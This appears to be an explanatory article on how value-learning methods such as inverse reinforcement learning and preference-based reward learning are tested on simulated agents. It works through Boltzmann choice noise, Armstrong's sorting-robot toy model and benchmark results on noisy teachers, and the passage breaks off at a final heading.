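# Toy models as tests of methods that learn what an agent values

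## How a value-learning method is tested on a simulated agent

Value learning means using evidence, such as choices, answers to questions or internal states, to try to work out what a person or an artificial agent wants. Economists have done it for decades, for instance to predict how car buyers will respond to a new tax. AI researchers took it up because the objectives of many tasks are hard to write out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write that goal as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, but most people can watch two attempts and say which was better.

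Some of these methods now run at a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, which one team fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It reports that the model improved route quality by 16 to 24%. However, there is no way to check directly whether the model weighs travel time, hills and scenery as the drivers did, because the drivers left only a record of their trips, and probably few of them could state their weights if asked.

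*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for methods that learn from comparisons, uses a program in place of a person. One reason it gives is that researchers have no access to a human's true reward function. Human answers are also too slow to collect every time someone changes an algorithm. A researcher specified the program's values, so the correct answer is known exactly.

### Reward functions, value functions and the inverse problem

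A *reward function* scores single states or actions by how good they are. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a delivery game on a grid. Under the game's reward function, a van loses 1 point for each move over plain road, gains 50 at the destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep.

A *state-value function* gives the total future reward that an agent can expect from a state onward, if it follows a certain policy (a rule for choosing actions). Take a van on plain road, three moves from the destination. Its next move costs 1 point, yet the state is worth 48 to a van that drives straight there: two moves at −1, then 50 on arrival. In general

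V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, the discount factor, shrinks the later ones. In the delivery game γ is 1, so nothing shrinks.

A *learned value function* is any function that is estimated from data and scores outcomes by how much a person or agent wants them. A reward function estimated from someone's choices is one example.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the best-known way to get such a function. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and finds good behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function behind observed, optimal behaviour. In the formal version in Arora and Doshi (2018), *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the method is given the agent's possible states and actions, the probabilities with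 which actions lead from one state to another, and recordings of what the agent did. It must then find the reward function that best explains the recordings. This function may differ from the true one, since many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A related method, *preference-based* learning, fits a reward function to a teacher's comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour.

### Planting the values and generating the choices

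Researchers give a simulated agent known values, let it make noisy choices, run the method on those choices, and score the method's estimate against the known values.

A list of weights is often enough for the first step. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) uses one weight vector over features such as speed and distance from the lane's centre as the human's true reward function in a simulated driving task. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) draws each of three weights from the same five numbers between −1 and 1, giving 125 possible simulated people per environment. Lee and colleagues instead use the rewards that came with existing robot simulations.

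Language models let researchers specify a simulated agent's values in writing. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user talking to a robot assistant. Its prompt contains a complete preference profile and an instruction not to invent anything else, so if the robot asks about something outside the profile, the model has to answer that it doesn't really care.

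Next, the simulated agent chooses. It can choose perfectly, like the "synthetic oracle" of Christiano and colleagues, which always picked the clip with the higher reward. Lee and colleagues call perfect teachers unrealistic and add *constructed noise*, meaning errors the researcher introduces by a chosen rule. One of their simulated teachers flips its answer 10% of the time. Another gives more weight to the end of a clip than the beginning. Others skip a comparison between two bad clips or call two similar clips equal. The simulated people in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) answer from a true reward function plus Gaussian noise.

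The usual choice, though, is the *Boltzmann rule*. An agent that follows it picks option i with probability

P(i) = exp(β·v(i)) / [sum of exp(β·v(j)) over all options j]

where v(i) is the value of option i and β is the rationality parameter. With only two options on offer this reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(v(A) − v(B)))).

At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the better option. At intermediate values of β, it errs more often when two options are closer in value. The two-option form is called the Bradley–Terry model, and the general form is called *softmax* in machine learning and *multinomial logit* in economics.

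Researchers choose the value of β themselves. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) tunes it until about 95% of the simulated answers agree with the planted reward. For a single pair of options whose rewards differ by one unit, 95% agreement would require a β of about 2.9. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescales the planted reward until the average preference probability is 0.9, which has a similar effect.

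This noise can represent mistakes, but Rawat and Rust show that economists derive the same formula from an agent that makes none. In the economists' version, every option has some extra appeal that only the agent can see. If these extras follow a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, which is skewed, the agent always takes the best option but still looks Boltzmann-random to an observer. The same simulated data can therefore represent a person who makes mistakes or one who has private reasons.

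### A worked example, and the score

An agent with β = 1 is assigned the values A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. When offered the options in pairs, it will choose A over B about 73% of the time and A over C about 88%.

For the third step, the method sees the choices and nothing else. It can undo the Boltzmann rule with the *log-odds* of each observed frequency, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because under that rule the log-odds equal β times the difference in value. Suppose that each pair comes up 1,000 times and that the counts land where the probabilities say they should:

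| Pair | Planted difference | First option chosen | Log-odds of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 731 of 1,000 | ln(731/269) = 1.00 |
| B over C | 1 | 731 of 1,000 | ln(731/269) = 1.00 |
| A over C | 2 | 881 of 1,000 | ln(881/119) = 2.00 |

The method can now set C at 0, which gives B = 1 and A = 2. An actual run would not produce exactly 731. The standard error of the estimated difference between A and B is about 0.23 with 100 comparisons and about 0.07 with 1,000, and it keeps shrinking with more data.

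The log-odds give only the differences between values, so planted values of 12, 11 and 10 would have produced the same choices, and setting C at 0 was a convention. Noise in the agent's choices makes it possible to estimate the size of those differences. An agent with no noise would always choose the option it values more, so its choices would reveal the order of the three options but not the distances between them.

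Methods for larger problems replace the table with a function, often a neural network, and adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the assumed choice rule. The principle and the test procedure stay the same. Knox and colleagues use the planted reward to generate the preferences, hide it from the method during learning, and then use it again to evaluate the result.

That evaluation is the fourth step, and Arora and Doshi discuss several ways to do it, each with a drawback. One is to measure the distance between the estimated and the planted reward function, but doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so two functions can differ widely in their numbers and still lead to the same actions. Another is to count the states in which the two policies agree, but a single wrong action in a crucial state may ruin the task. They prefer to measure the inverse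 learning error, which is how much *true* reward an agent loses by following the policy that is best under the estimated rewards. They note that this requires the true reward function, which limits where anyone can use it.

The small example shows that a method's score can depend heavily on the measure. Suppose a poor method returns A = 2, B = −3 and C = 0. An agent that uses this estimate to choose among the three options takes A, the best one, and loses nothing, so the inverse learning error is zero. If A is removed, the same agent takes C, although B was worth 1 more. *Recovery* of the planted values always means recovery by some stated measure. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* reports three measures, because each variant of its method is expected to do best on the one it was built for.

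The common score in preference-based learning is a ratio. Lee and colleagues train one agent on the learned reward function and another on the planted one, then divide the first agent's true return by the second's. A ratio of 1 means that learning from comparisons worked as well as training on the planted reward function.

Knox and colleagues ran all four steps on 100 randomly generated delivery grids. They compared the theory that a teacher judges a stretch of driving by the sum of its rewards with the theory that the teacher judges it by its *regret*, which measures how far the driving fell short of the best available. They used each theory to simulate preferences and then to learn rewards from those preferences. The regret theory led to near-optimal driving on more of the grids at every dataset size.

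They also collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. To score what the method learned from these, they still needed to know the correct rewards, so they first taught the participants the game's rewards, expressed as dollars gained and lost. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and scored the result by the task's own reward. On simulated robots, the human answers were mostly between half as efficient and just as efficient as the synthetic ones, though each human result comes from a single run. In both studies, the researchers set the goal, and people made errors in judging behavior against it. Christiano and colleagues also trained a backflip, which had no ready-made reward, so they had no score to report and showed videos instead.

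### Two kinds of stand-in

In all of these simulations a program takes the place of the person (or other agent) whose values the method is meant to learn. Other toy models leave the agent out and simulate the *result* of learning. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write a learned reward as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of an outcome and X is an error. They make assumptions about how X is distributed, in particular about how often it is extremely large, and then work out what happens to V when an AI system is trained to make U as high as possible. There are no choices to observe in this set-up and no inference to run. The researcher plants the true values and the errors of the learned function together.

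A simulated noisy agent makes errors in its choices, whereas a simulated learned value function has errors in the values themselves. In the worked example, the noisy agent picks B over A about 27% of the time, but it always values A more, and a method with enough data will recover that preference. With the same true values, a learned value function with errors of −0.4 for A, +0.8 for B and +0.1 for C scores the options at 1.6, 1.8 and 0.1. Anything that maximises this function will always choose B, and repeating the choice will not correct the error. A simulated agent is therefore suited to testing whether a method can find the values behind imperfect choices. The simulated learned function is suited to the later question of how much harm an imperfect estimate does once something acts on it.

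### What a passed test might support

Suppose that a method passes the test by recovering a simulated agent's planted values to within a small error. The most modest claim is that the method *can* work, because it gets the right answer from the choices of at least one agent with known values and known noise. A bolder claim might be that for any agent with fixed values that chooses by the Boltzmann rule with a known β, the estimated differences will approach the planted ones as comparisons accumulate. The boldest claim is that the method will recover what real agents value from their choices, such as the trips of actual drivers or the answers of actual raters.

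## Armstrong's sorting robot, a toy model worked through

The simulated agents described so far mostly chose according to a single, consistent set of values, but people may not have one. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a research agenda that starts from this problem. Its goal is to turn one person's preferences at one moment, contradictions included, into a single *utility function*, which scores every possible outcome by how much that person wants it. An AI system would collect many *partial preferences*, Armstrong's name for the small comparisons that people make inside their mental models of a situation, along with the strength of each. It would then group the similar ones, combine them, and adjust the result to fit what the person wants their own preferences to be like. The agenda uses mental models because behaviour alone cannot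 show what an irrational agent wants, as Mindermann and Armstrong argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Armstrong put the chance of reaching safe AI by this route at 10% or a little more.

### The robot and its partial preferences

In *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019), Armstrong applies the procedure to a robot in a room with a conveyor belt and four bins. Blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") appear on the belt, and the robot's job is to sort them. The belt moves one square to the right at each of 1,000 time steps and eventually carries the objects out of the room for good. The robot can move, pick up one object at a time and put it down.

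Armstrong imagines that sloppy training has left this robot with many internal models instead of one goal. Each partial preference compares situations that are identical except for the position of one object. The earlier *Toy model piece #4* (2019) defines a partial preference more exactly, as a set of possible worlds plus a rule that turns each of them into a slightly different, worse world. For someone who prefers a chocolate ice cream to a kick in the groin, the rule swaps the ice cream for the kick and changes nothing else. If someone thinks that more people are better, the rule removes one person. That rule can apply repeatedly, so it ranks a chain of worlds.

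To find the partial preferences, a questioner uses *one-step hypotheticals*, brief descriptions of a situation that lead the listener to picture it and form a preference. Some questions need more thought. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of whether ten firefighters should enter the burning cathedral of Notre-Dame to save a relic, at a 10% risk that all of them die. The answer probably combines several partial preferences. The robot does something similar on a smaller scale when someone asks it to compare the rube bin with the conveyor belt. It compares the bin with the floor and then the floor with the belt.

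The robot also gives a somewhat different strength each time it hears the same question in different words. Each partial preference therefore has a mean weight and a standard deviation. The mean weights are:

| Partial preference | Rube | Blegg |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over conveyor belt | 2 | none |
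| Staying put on the belt over moving one square right | 1 | 1 |

The robot's preferences about bleggs are weaker, so Armstrong subtracts 3 from each of the first four weights. This would give the preference for the floor over the belt a weight of −1, but weights cannot be negative, so he sets it to 0 and treats the preference as non-existent. Finally, the robot has a whim about any two floor squares, preferring one to the other with a weight of 0.001.

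### One value from three answers

The robot's answers about rubes contradict each other. Moving a rube from the wrong bin to the floor gains 12, and moving it from the floor to the right bin gains another 12, for a total of 24. But when the robot compares the two bins directly, it puts the gap at 20, so no set of values fits its answers exactly. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, the gaps added up because one set of values had generated all of them.

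Armstrong first tried turning each partial preference into a separate utility function and adding these together. *Toy model piece #5* (2019) explains why this fails. Suppose that a person prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and B to E, all equally strongly. The sum gives A and B the same utility, although the person prefers A to B directly. This is because B's utility also includes the preferences for B over D and E, which the person hasn't compared with A. If the person also preferred B to a sixth option, B would have a higher utility than A.

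His replacement is an *energy-minimising* formula. If a partial preference of weight w ranks outcome H above outcome G, the utility function U should ideally put them exactly w apart. The formula measures how far U misses each of these gaps:

E(U) = sum over all partial preferences i of wᵢ × average of (wᵢ − [U(H) − U(G)])²

The average is there because one partial preference can cover several pairs of outcomes. The best U is the one with the smallest E.

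Here the weight sets both the size of the gap and how much a miss counts. Armstrong says that these two roles could be separate in other agents but generally seem to go together in humans.

For rubes, let the floor be worth 0, the right bin x and the wrong bin −x. (The two comparisons with the floor have equal weights, so the best solution is symmetrical.) Then

E = 20(20 − 2x)² + 12(12 − x)² + 12(12 − x)²

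and E is smallest when x = 544/52, or about 10.46. In general, with a for the weight of the direct comparison between the bins and b for the weight of each comparison with the floor,

x = (a² + b²) / (2a + b).

For bleggs, weights of 17 and 9 give about 8.60. Armstrong reports these values. They are compromises and match none of the three answers about rubes exactly. The gap between the bins is 20.92 instead of 20, and the gaps to the floor are 10.46 instead of 12.

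We can't compare 10.46 with a value set in advance, because Armstrong specified only the robot's partial preferences. His agenda constructs the utility function from those preferences, since it may not exist beforehand. The usual test for a simulated agent, whether the method recovers the utility function the agent was given, therefore does not apply. A reader can still check the arithmetic and judge whether the results make sense, which they don't for bleggs on the conveyor belt.

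### Bleggs on the conveyor belt

In *Toy model piece #5*, two outcomes are *linked* if a chain of comparisons connects them. Given the utility of one outcome in a linked group, the formula determines the utilities of all the others. The formula doesn't determine how the groups compare with each other, so Armstrong adds the convention that all groups have the same average utility.

Rubes cause no trouble because the robot prefers a rube on the floor to one on the belt, and that comparison links the belt to the rest of the room. The robot loses 4.44 when a rube falls off the end of the belt.

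For bleggs, the link is missing, and only the robot's dislike of each step to the right remains, with a weight of 1. The four belt positions and the exit therefore form a separate group, in which each value is 1 lower than the one before and the average is 0. A blegg is worth 2, 1, 0 and −1 at the four belt positions, and −2 when it has left the room.

This makes a blegg at the left end of the belt more valuable than one on the floor, which is worth 0. Armstrong calls the values very odd and says common sense would make them 0, −1, −2 and −3, with −4 for leaving the room. He notes that the belt positions seldom matter, because the robot can lift an object off the belt at any time before the end of the episode. But a robot still holding a blegg at the last step, too far from the bins, would do better to drop it at the left end of the belt than on the floor. The penalty for losing a blegg is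 also half the common-sense value.

The two roles of the weight make this worse. A preference with a weight of 0 drops out of E, so the formula treats a robot that is quite sure it likes the belt and the floor equally the same as a robot that nobody has asked. The right response would be to set the belt and the floor equal in the first case and to ask the robot in the second.

A reader of an earlier version of the model had raised a more worrying case. Suppose someone prefers more social connection when everyone's basic needs are met, and a country with a good safety net when living in extreme poverty. The first preference ranks only good worlds, and the second ranks only bad ones. If no other preference links the two groups, the convention gives them the same average utility. One more question would fix this, but only if somebody notices the comparison is missing.

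### Preferences about preferences

The agenda also uses *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what one's preferences should be. Armstrong gives the robot two. The first, with a weight of 2, is that only the preferences involving bins should matter. The second, with a weight of 1, is that the preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other.

Meta-preferences change the weights of ordinary preferences. The first meta-preference can lower the weight of any preference that does not involve a bin by up to 2. The floor's advantage over the belt has a weight of 2 and the dislike of steps to the right has a weight of 1, so both fall to zero, which removes the odd values for bleggs. This repair depends on a meta-preference that Armstrong happened to give the robot. If its weight had been 0.5, the value of a blegg on the belt would still have started at 1 and fallen to −1 at the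 exit.

The wish for symmetry moves each remaining weight by 1. The weights for rubes fall from 20, 12 and 12 to 19, 11 and 11, and those for bleggs rise from 17, 9 and 9 to 18, 10 and 10. The formula then gives about 9.84 for rubes and 9.22 for bleggs, so the robot still cares slightly more about rubes. A shift of 1.5 would have made the two equal.

The standard deviations have not been used so far. Armstrong adds a possible third meta-preference, about the synthesis itself, for reducing each weight by its standard deviation before combining the preferences. He reports that this lowers the two values to 9 and 8.40. The formula gives those figures if the standard deviation is 1 for the comparison between the bins and 2 for the comparisons with the floor. The final utility function then depends on how much weight this meta-preference has relative to the default procedure. Somebody has to choose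 the default's weight, since the robot's ordinary preferences don't determine it.

In the earlier examples, more data reduced the effect of noise. Here, more questions would give a more precise estimate of the mean weight of 12, but the standard deviation across phrasings would stay at about 2, and so would the penalty. The penalty may be reasonable if the answers vary because the robot is unsure what it wants. It's harder to justify if the robot knows what it wants and some of the questions are badly worded.

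### A second robot and unfamiliar objects

Armstrong next adds a second robot that does the same work. Before they begin, the first robot says it gives equal weight to objects it sorts and objects the other sorts. Halfway through, it says it wants to achieve at least as much as the other robot, and that it puts its own score first until it does.

U is the first robot's score and U′ is the second's. The later answers roughly fit a robot whose goal is to maximise the smaller of 2U and U + U′, though Armstrong uses a smoothed version. If the first robot has 10 points and the second has 20, the smaller number is 2U = 20, and only the first robot's own work can raise it. If the scores are reversed, the smaller number is U + U′ = 30, and a point from either robot raises it equally.

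The synthesis then has to choose between the robot's early answers and its later ones. Armstrong suggests that the robot might have a strong meta-preference for using its future answers, while wrongly believing that they will match its current ones. In that case, the synthesis should use the later answers, which correct the robot's ignorance about itself.

Then purple cubes and purple eggs arrive. The robot might ignore them, which requires a sharp boundary between a purplish rube and a reddish purple cube. It might treat them as partial rubes and bleggs and scale the reward to match, or put them in the two spare bins. Armstrong says the choice will depend on how machine learning extends the concepts, on the designer's defaults, or on the robot's meta-preferences. A purple icosahedron is even harder to classify. Its colour is halfway between red and blue, so a robot with sensitive fingers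 might call it a rube because of its sharp edges, while another robot might call it a blegg. Armstrong later continued this work by studying how goals should change as an agent's model of the world changes, which AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) covers.

The last complication is a stream of very strange objects, some of them alive or floating, and a button that stops them from appearing. A robot that cares only about the bins has no reason to press the button, because it can ignore the objects. If the belt penalties are still in its utility function, a cautious robot might press it, since any strange object that leaves the room could count as a lost rube or blegg. For a rube glued to a blegg, the possible loss is 4.44 + 2 = 6.44. If the robot instead put the object in the wrong bin, it could lose 8.60 or 10.46. Armstrong values pressing the button at up to 6.44,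 the smallest of these losses. The meta-preference that only bins should matter therefore removes both the odd values and the robot's only reason to be careful here.

### The step that Armstrong does by hand

All these calculations take the weights as given. A real questioner would start from answers and would have to decide which questions were versions of the same one. Armstrong leaves that to machine learning. An algorithm would group the different phrasings of each comparison and compute the mean and standard deviation of the answers. It might also learn that one floor square is about as good as another, so that it can ignore the whims with a weight of 0.001.

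However, the toy model contains no such algorithm. Armstrong invented the variation between phrasings and the whims about floor squares, then assumed that machine learning would correctly label the variation as noise and the whims as unimportant. He acknowledges this and writes that this part of the example could benefit most from a real machine-learning agent. He says he included the artificial noise to show what role he expects machine learning to play in more realistic cases.

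Mistakes in this step would change the results. Suppose a questioner asks for the same comparison of the bins in ten phrasings, and the algorithm counts them as ten separate preferences with a weight of 20 each. The value of x for rubes then falls from 10.46 to 10.06 only because the questioner asked about the bins more often than about the floor. Grouping too many questions together could be worse. The robot prefers the rube bin by 20 for a rube and the blegg bin by 17 for a blegg. An algorithm that ignored the object and averaged equal numbers of both answers would calculate a preference of 1.5 for the rube bin, which could make the robot seem almost indifferent to where things go.

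The colours and shapes in this room make the relevant distinction obvious, so nobody would make that second mistake here. With people, it is often unclear which distinctions matter. If someone answers a reworded question differently, they may have slipped, or the new wording may have reminded them of something they care about. Armstrong never has to tell these apart, because he wrote the answers and knows which differences he meant as noise.

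Armstrong was at first more optimistic, writing in the agenda that standard machine learning techniques should already be able to extend partial preferences to all possible situations. One reader replied that they valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any. Armstrong answered that this problem belonged to an earlier stage, in which the AI system works out what a person's concepts refer to. He agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it.

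*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) criticises the agenda for having too many hand-designed parts. It compares the agenda to image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features by hand before larger models with more computing power did better. On this view, Armstrong should leave more of the structure to learning. The toy model can't help settle this, because he did by hand even the part that he wanted to leave to learning.

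Armstrong would have preferred to use an existing agent with several overlapping and slightly contradictory models, but he could not find a good example in the machine-learning literature, especially one transparent enough to interpret. These requirements are probably hard to satisfy together. An agent trained on one reward function in one environment may have few contradictory preferences to combine, and it usually can't answer questions about hypotheticals. A large network with messier training might have plenty of contradictions, but if researchers can't read its internal models, they can't tell whether the synthesis represents them fairly. Language models, which can at least answer questions phrased in many ways, later became a candidate for such an agent.

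Armstrong used the robot to make the agenda easier to understand, to find out where it works well and where it doesn't, and to give other people something specific to criticise. He did not present the robot as proof that his procedure works. Working through the example had already made him suspect there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. He asked in particular for criticism that would make the model more realistic for humans.

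### Errors that the respondent does not notice

A commenter on *Full toy model for preference learning* raised a problem of that kind. A model of human values that relies on survey answers needs to account for systematic difficulties in answering, including ones people don't know they have. For example, the commenter said, people have trouble using a consistent scale for values that differ by several orders of magnitude. The commenter thought a better model would add a layer between what people want and what they answer, and would learn about these difficulties from other kinds of data.

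The robot's weights illustrate the objection. Armstrong intends the answers of 12, 12 and 20 as a real contradiction between the robot's internal models, but they would also fit a robot with consistent values that understates large differences. Such a robot could value the right bin at 12, the floor at 0 and the wrong bin at −12, and report the gap of 24 as 20. The same tendency would explain the answers about bleggs, if the robot reports a gap of 18 as 17.

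For this second robot the correct value of x is 12, but the synthesis returns 10.46. Asking more questions does not help, because the robot understates the gap between the bins every time. The penalty for uncertain weights does not help either. With the standard deviations that reproduce Armstrong's figures, the biased answer varies the least of the three, so it loses the least weight. The two robots give identical answers, so only someone who knows how they were built can tell which one needs a correction rather than a compromise.

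The comment has no reply, but the agenda partly answers it. Armstrong defines partial preferences there as features of a person's internal mental model, and treats stated preferences only as evidence about them. He expects this evidence to be good when people are likely to describe their internal models truthfully, and suggests using results from psychology to identify when they are. He also writes that combining partial preferences seems fairly robust, and that defining them is the tricky part. The toy model shows the combination in detail and takes the weights as given, so it leaves out most of what Armstrong considers difficult in the agenda.

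The robot in the toy model makes one mistake that it doesn't notice. It believes that it will not care which robot does the sorting. The synthesis can correct this because the later answers contradict the earlier ones, and because Armstrong stipulates that the procedure knows what the later answers will be. If the robot made the same mistake at both times, its answers would agree and nothing would prompt a correction.

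*Some Comments* raises a similar worry about meta-preferences, that people often say things about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous if an AI system acted on them. In the toy model, a sensible meta-preference cleaned up the values on the conveyor belt, but a foolish one could change them just as much. If the robot said, with a weight of 20, that preferences involving bins should *not* matter, the same procedure would delete every reason it has to sort anything.

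In the discussion that followed, one participant suggested that the AI system find every reasonable way to generalise from a person's answers, then ask about cases where these generalisations conflict. The critic doubted that people can reliably tell an AI what they value through text, even with prompting, and said the wish to protect one's self-image can distort answers about remote situations. Well-chosen questions would probably have caught the missing comparison between the belt and the floor. They would help much less if the new answers were biased too, because each biased answer would add to the evidence for the wrong generalisation.

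## Constructed noise compared with the errors of real people

The robot at the end of the previous section, which understates large gaps, errs in the same direction every time. Most simulated teachers err at random. Random errors are easy to program, and a method can average them out if it gets enough answers. But a good score with such a teacher is a reason to trust the method with people only if people make similar errors or the differences don't matter much.

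### Rules for generating errors

Three rules are common. *Jitter* adds a random amount to the value of each option before the agent chooses. If these amounts are Gaussian with standard deviation s, and the program draws them separately for the two options, then

P(A over B) = Φ((v(A) − v(B)) / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Random flips* leave the values alone and reverse the finished answer with a fixed probability ε. The third rule is the Boltzmann rule, under which errors become rarer as the gap in value grows.

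Christiano and colleagues combined two of these ideas in the choice rule that their method assumes. It treats a person as following the Boltzmann rule 90% of the time and answering at random the other 10%. They reasoned that people make some slips however obvious the right answer is. The rules give these chances of a wrong answer:

| Gap in value | Jitter, s = 1 | Flips, ε = 10% | Boltzmann, β = 1 | Boltzmann with 10% random answers |
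|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 10% | 38% | 39% |
| 1 | 24% | 10% | 27% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 10% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| 6 | 0.001% | 10% | 0.25% | 5.2% |

Jitter and the Boltzmann rule are hard to tell apart when the options are close, but at a gap of 6 their error rates differ by a factor of more than 200. This matters when a person slips on an easy question. Under the pure Boltzmann rule, such a slip is a 1-in-400 event, so the best fit to the data shrinks the estimated gap to make the slip more probable. If the rule allows for some random answers, a few slips affect the estimate much less.

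The effect of jitter also depends on when the program draws the random amounts. If it draws new ones for each question, as it does for the weights of Armstrong's robot, they average out over many questions. If it draws them only once per simulated person, they never average out and in effect give that person different values.

The benchmark by Lee and colleagues builds its simulated teachers from one formula. A clip has H time steps with rewards r₁ to r_H, and the teacher scores it as

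R = sum over t of γ^(H−t) · r_t

before applying the Boltzmann rule to the difference between two scores. The perfect teacher, Oracle, has γ = 1 and an infinite β. Each of the other five departs from Oracle in one respect. Stoc has β = 1, so it makes Boltzmann errors. Myopic has γ = 0.9, so in a clip of 50 steps the last 10 account for about 65% of the total weight. The remaining three are the teachers mentioned earlier that flip some answers (Mistake), skip pairs of bad clips (Skip) and call similar clips equal (Equal).

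Skip and Equal use a threshold of 10% of the reward the current agent earns, on average, over the length of a clip. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so a clip that was worth judging early in training may not be later. Lee and colleagues made it adaptive because reward scales differ between tasks. But they kept β at 1 for every task, so Stoc probably makes far fewer errors in some tasks than in others.

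### How far the algorithms fell

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE, which lets a simulated robot explore on its own before it asks for any comparisons, and an updated version of the algorithm of Christiano and colleagues. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. The benchmark shows these results as charts, but Cheng, Xiong and colleagues reran PEBBLE with all the teachers except Stoc and printed the numbers in *RIME* (2024). Walker and Quadruped are simulated robots that learn to walk on two and four legs, scored by the planted reward they earn. Button Press and Hammer are tasks for a robot arm, scored by how often it succeeds.

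| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistake, 10% flips | 749 | – | 93% | – |
| Mistake, 30% flips | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

The differences among the first four rows are mostly small compared with the variation between runs. Oracle's 37% on Hammer, for instance, has a standard deviation of 45 points. The fall at 30% flips is much clearer. PEBBLE lost half its score on Walker and four fifths on Quadruped, even though it got twice as many answers on Walker as at 10% flips.

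The result for Myopic is more surprising, because it is the only teacher in the table with a systematic error. It always judges a clip mostly by its end, yet PEBBLE lost only about 13% on Walker and nothing on the other tasks. This is probably because a robot that walks well at the end of a short clip usually walked well at the beginning too, so the bias seldom changes the teacher's answer. A task in which the robot must take a risk early to benefit later would be a harder test of this teacher.

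### Errors that repetition corrects

Consider two teachers who each get a quarter of the questions wrong. The first flips answers at random. If a researcher asks every question several times and goes with the majority, the errors soon disappear:

| Times asked | Wrong after a majority vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 11 | 3.4% |
| 21 | 0.6% |

The second teacher always gets the same quarter of the questions wrong. For example, that quarter might be the questions about driving at night, where this teacher always prefers the worse drive because the clips are dark. After 21 repetitions, the majority answer to each of these questions is still wrong, so the error rate is still 25%.

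Repeating questions also misleads researchers about which teacher is more reliable. When asked the same question twice, the random teacher gives different answers 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), and a researcher can use this rate to estimate how noisy the answers are. The other teacher never contradicts itself, so a researcher who measured quality by consistency would conclude that it makes no mistakes.

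In practice, algorithms rarely repeat a question exactly, but they fit one reward function to all the answers, so random errors on similar questions cancel out in much the same way. Cheng and colleagues showed this with their own algorithm at a flip rate of 30%. Doubling the number of answers raised the score on Walker from 493 to 741, and success at Button Press from 39% to 80%. But answers from people take time to collect. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimate that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time.

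Pooling similar questions doesn't help with the night-time teacher either. A flexible reward function will fit the teacher's answers closely by learning that one style of driving is better by day and another by night. More data would only make the estimate more certain, and nothing in the answers shows that the night-time preference is a mistake.

Even random flips cause some errors that more data can't fix. If A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0 and the flip rate is 25%, the teacher picks the better option 75% of the time in every pair. It would do the same if A were worth 10. In both cases, a method that assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 returns values of about 1.5, 0.8 and 0, which are in the right order but the wrong distances apart. Boltzmann errors preserve the distances because their frequency depends on the gap between the values. A test that uses the Boltzmann rule therefore gives the method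 information about the size of each preference that real errors may not contain.

### Filtering out wrong answers

Cheng and colleagues designed their algorithm, RIME, to find and remove wrong answers. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. An answer to which the reward model assigns a very low probability early in training is therefore more likely to be wrong.

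RIME scores each answer as −ln(p), where p is the probability that the reward model gave to that answer. If the model gives every correct answer a probability of at least 90%, a wrong answer gets at most 10% and scores at least 2.3. RIME uses this kind of reasoning to set a threshold, and ignores answers that score above it. The threshold starts lenient, because the robot keeps producing behaviour that the model hasn't seen before, and tightens later. RIME reverses an answer if it scores above 3·ln(10), about 6.9, which means the model gave it a probability of less than 1 in 1,000. RIME also trains the reward model before the first question, so that its early decisions about which answers to use are less arbitrary.

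This method raised the average score over five flip rates from PEBBLE's 692 to 838 on Walker and doubled it on Quadruped, but made no difference on Half-Cheetah, another simulated runner. A simpler filter that drops a fixed share of the most improbable answers also helped when 30% of answers were flipped, but label smoothing, which trains the model to be less confident in every answer, did not.

This kind of filter relies on wrong answers looking like exceptions, but the night-time teacher's wrong answers all fit a simple pattern. Once the reward model had learned that pattern, a *correct* answer about night driving would look improbable, and RIME might discard it.

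### Errors that depend on the question

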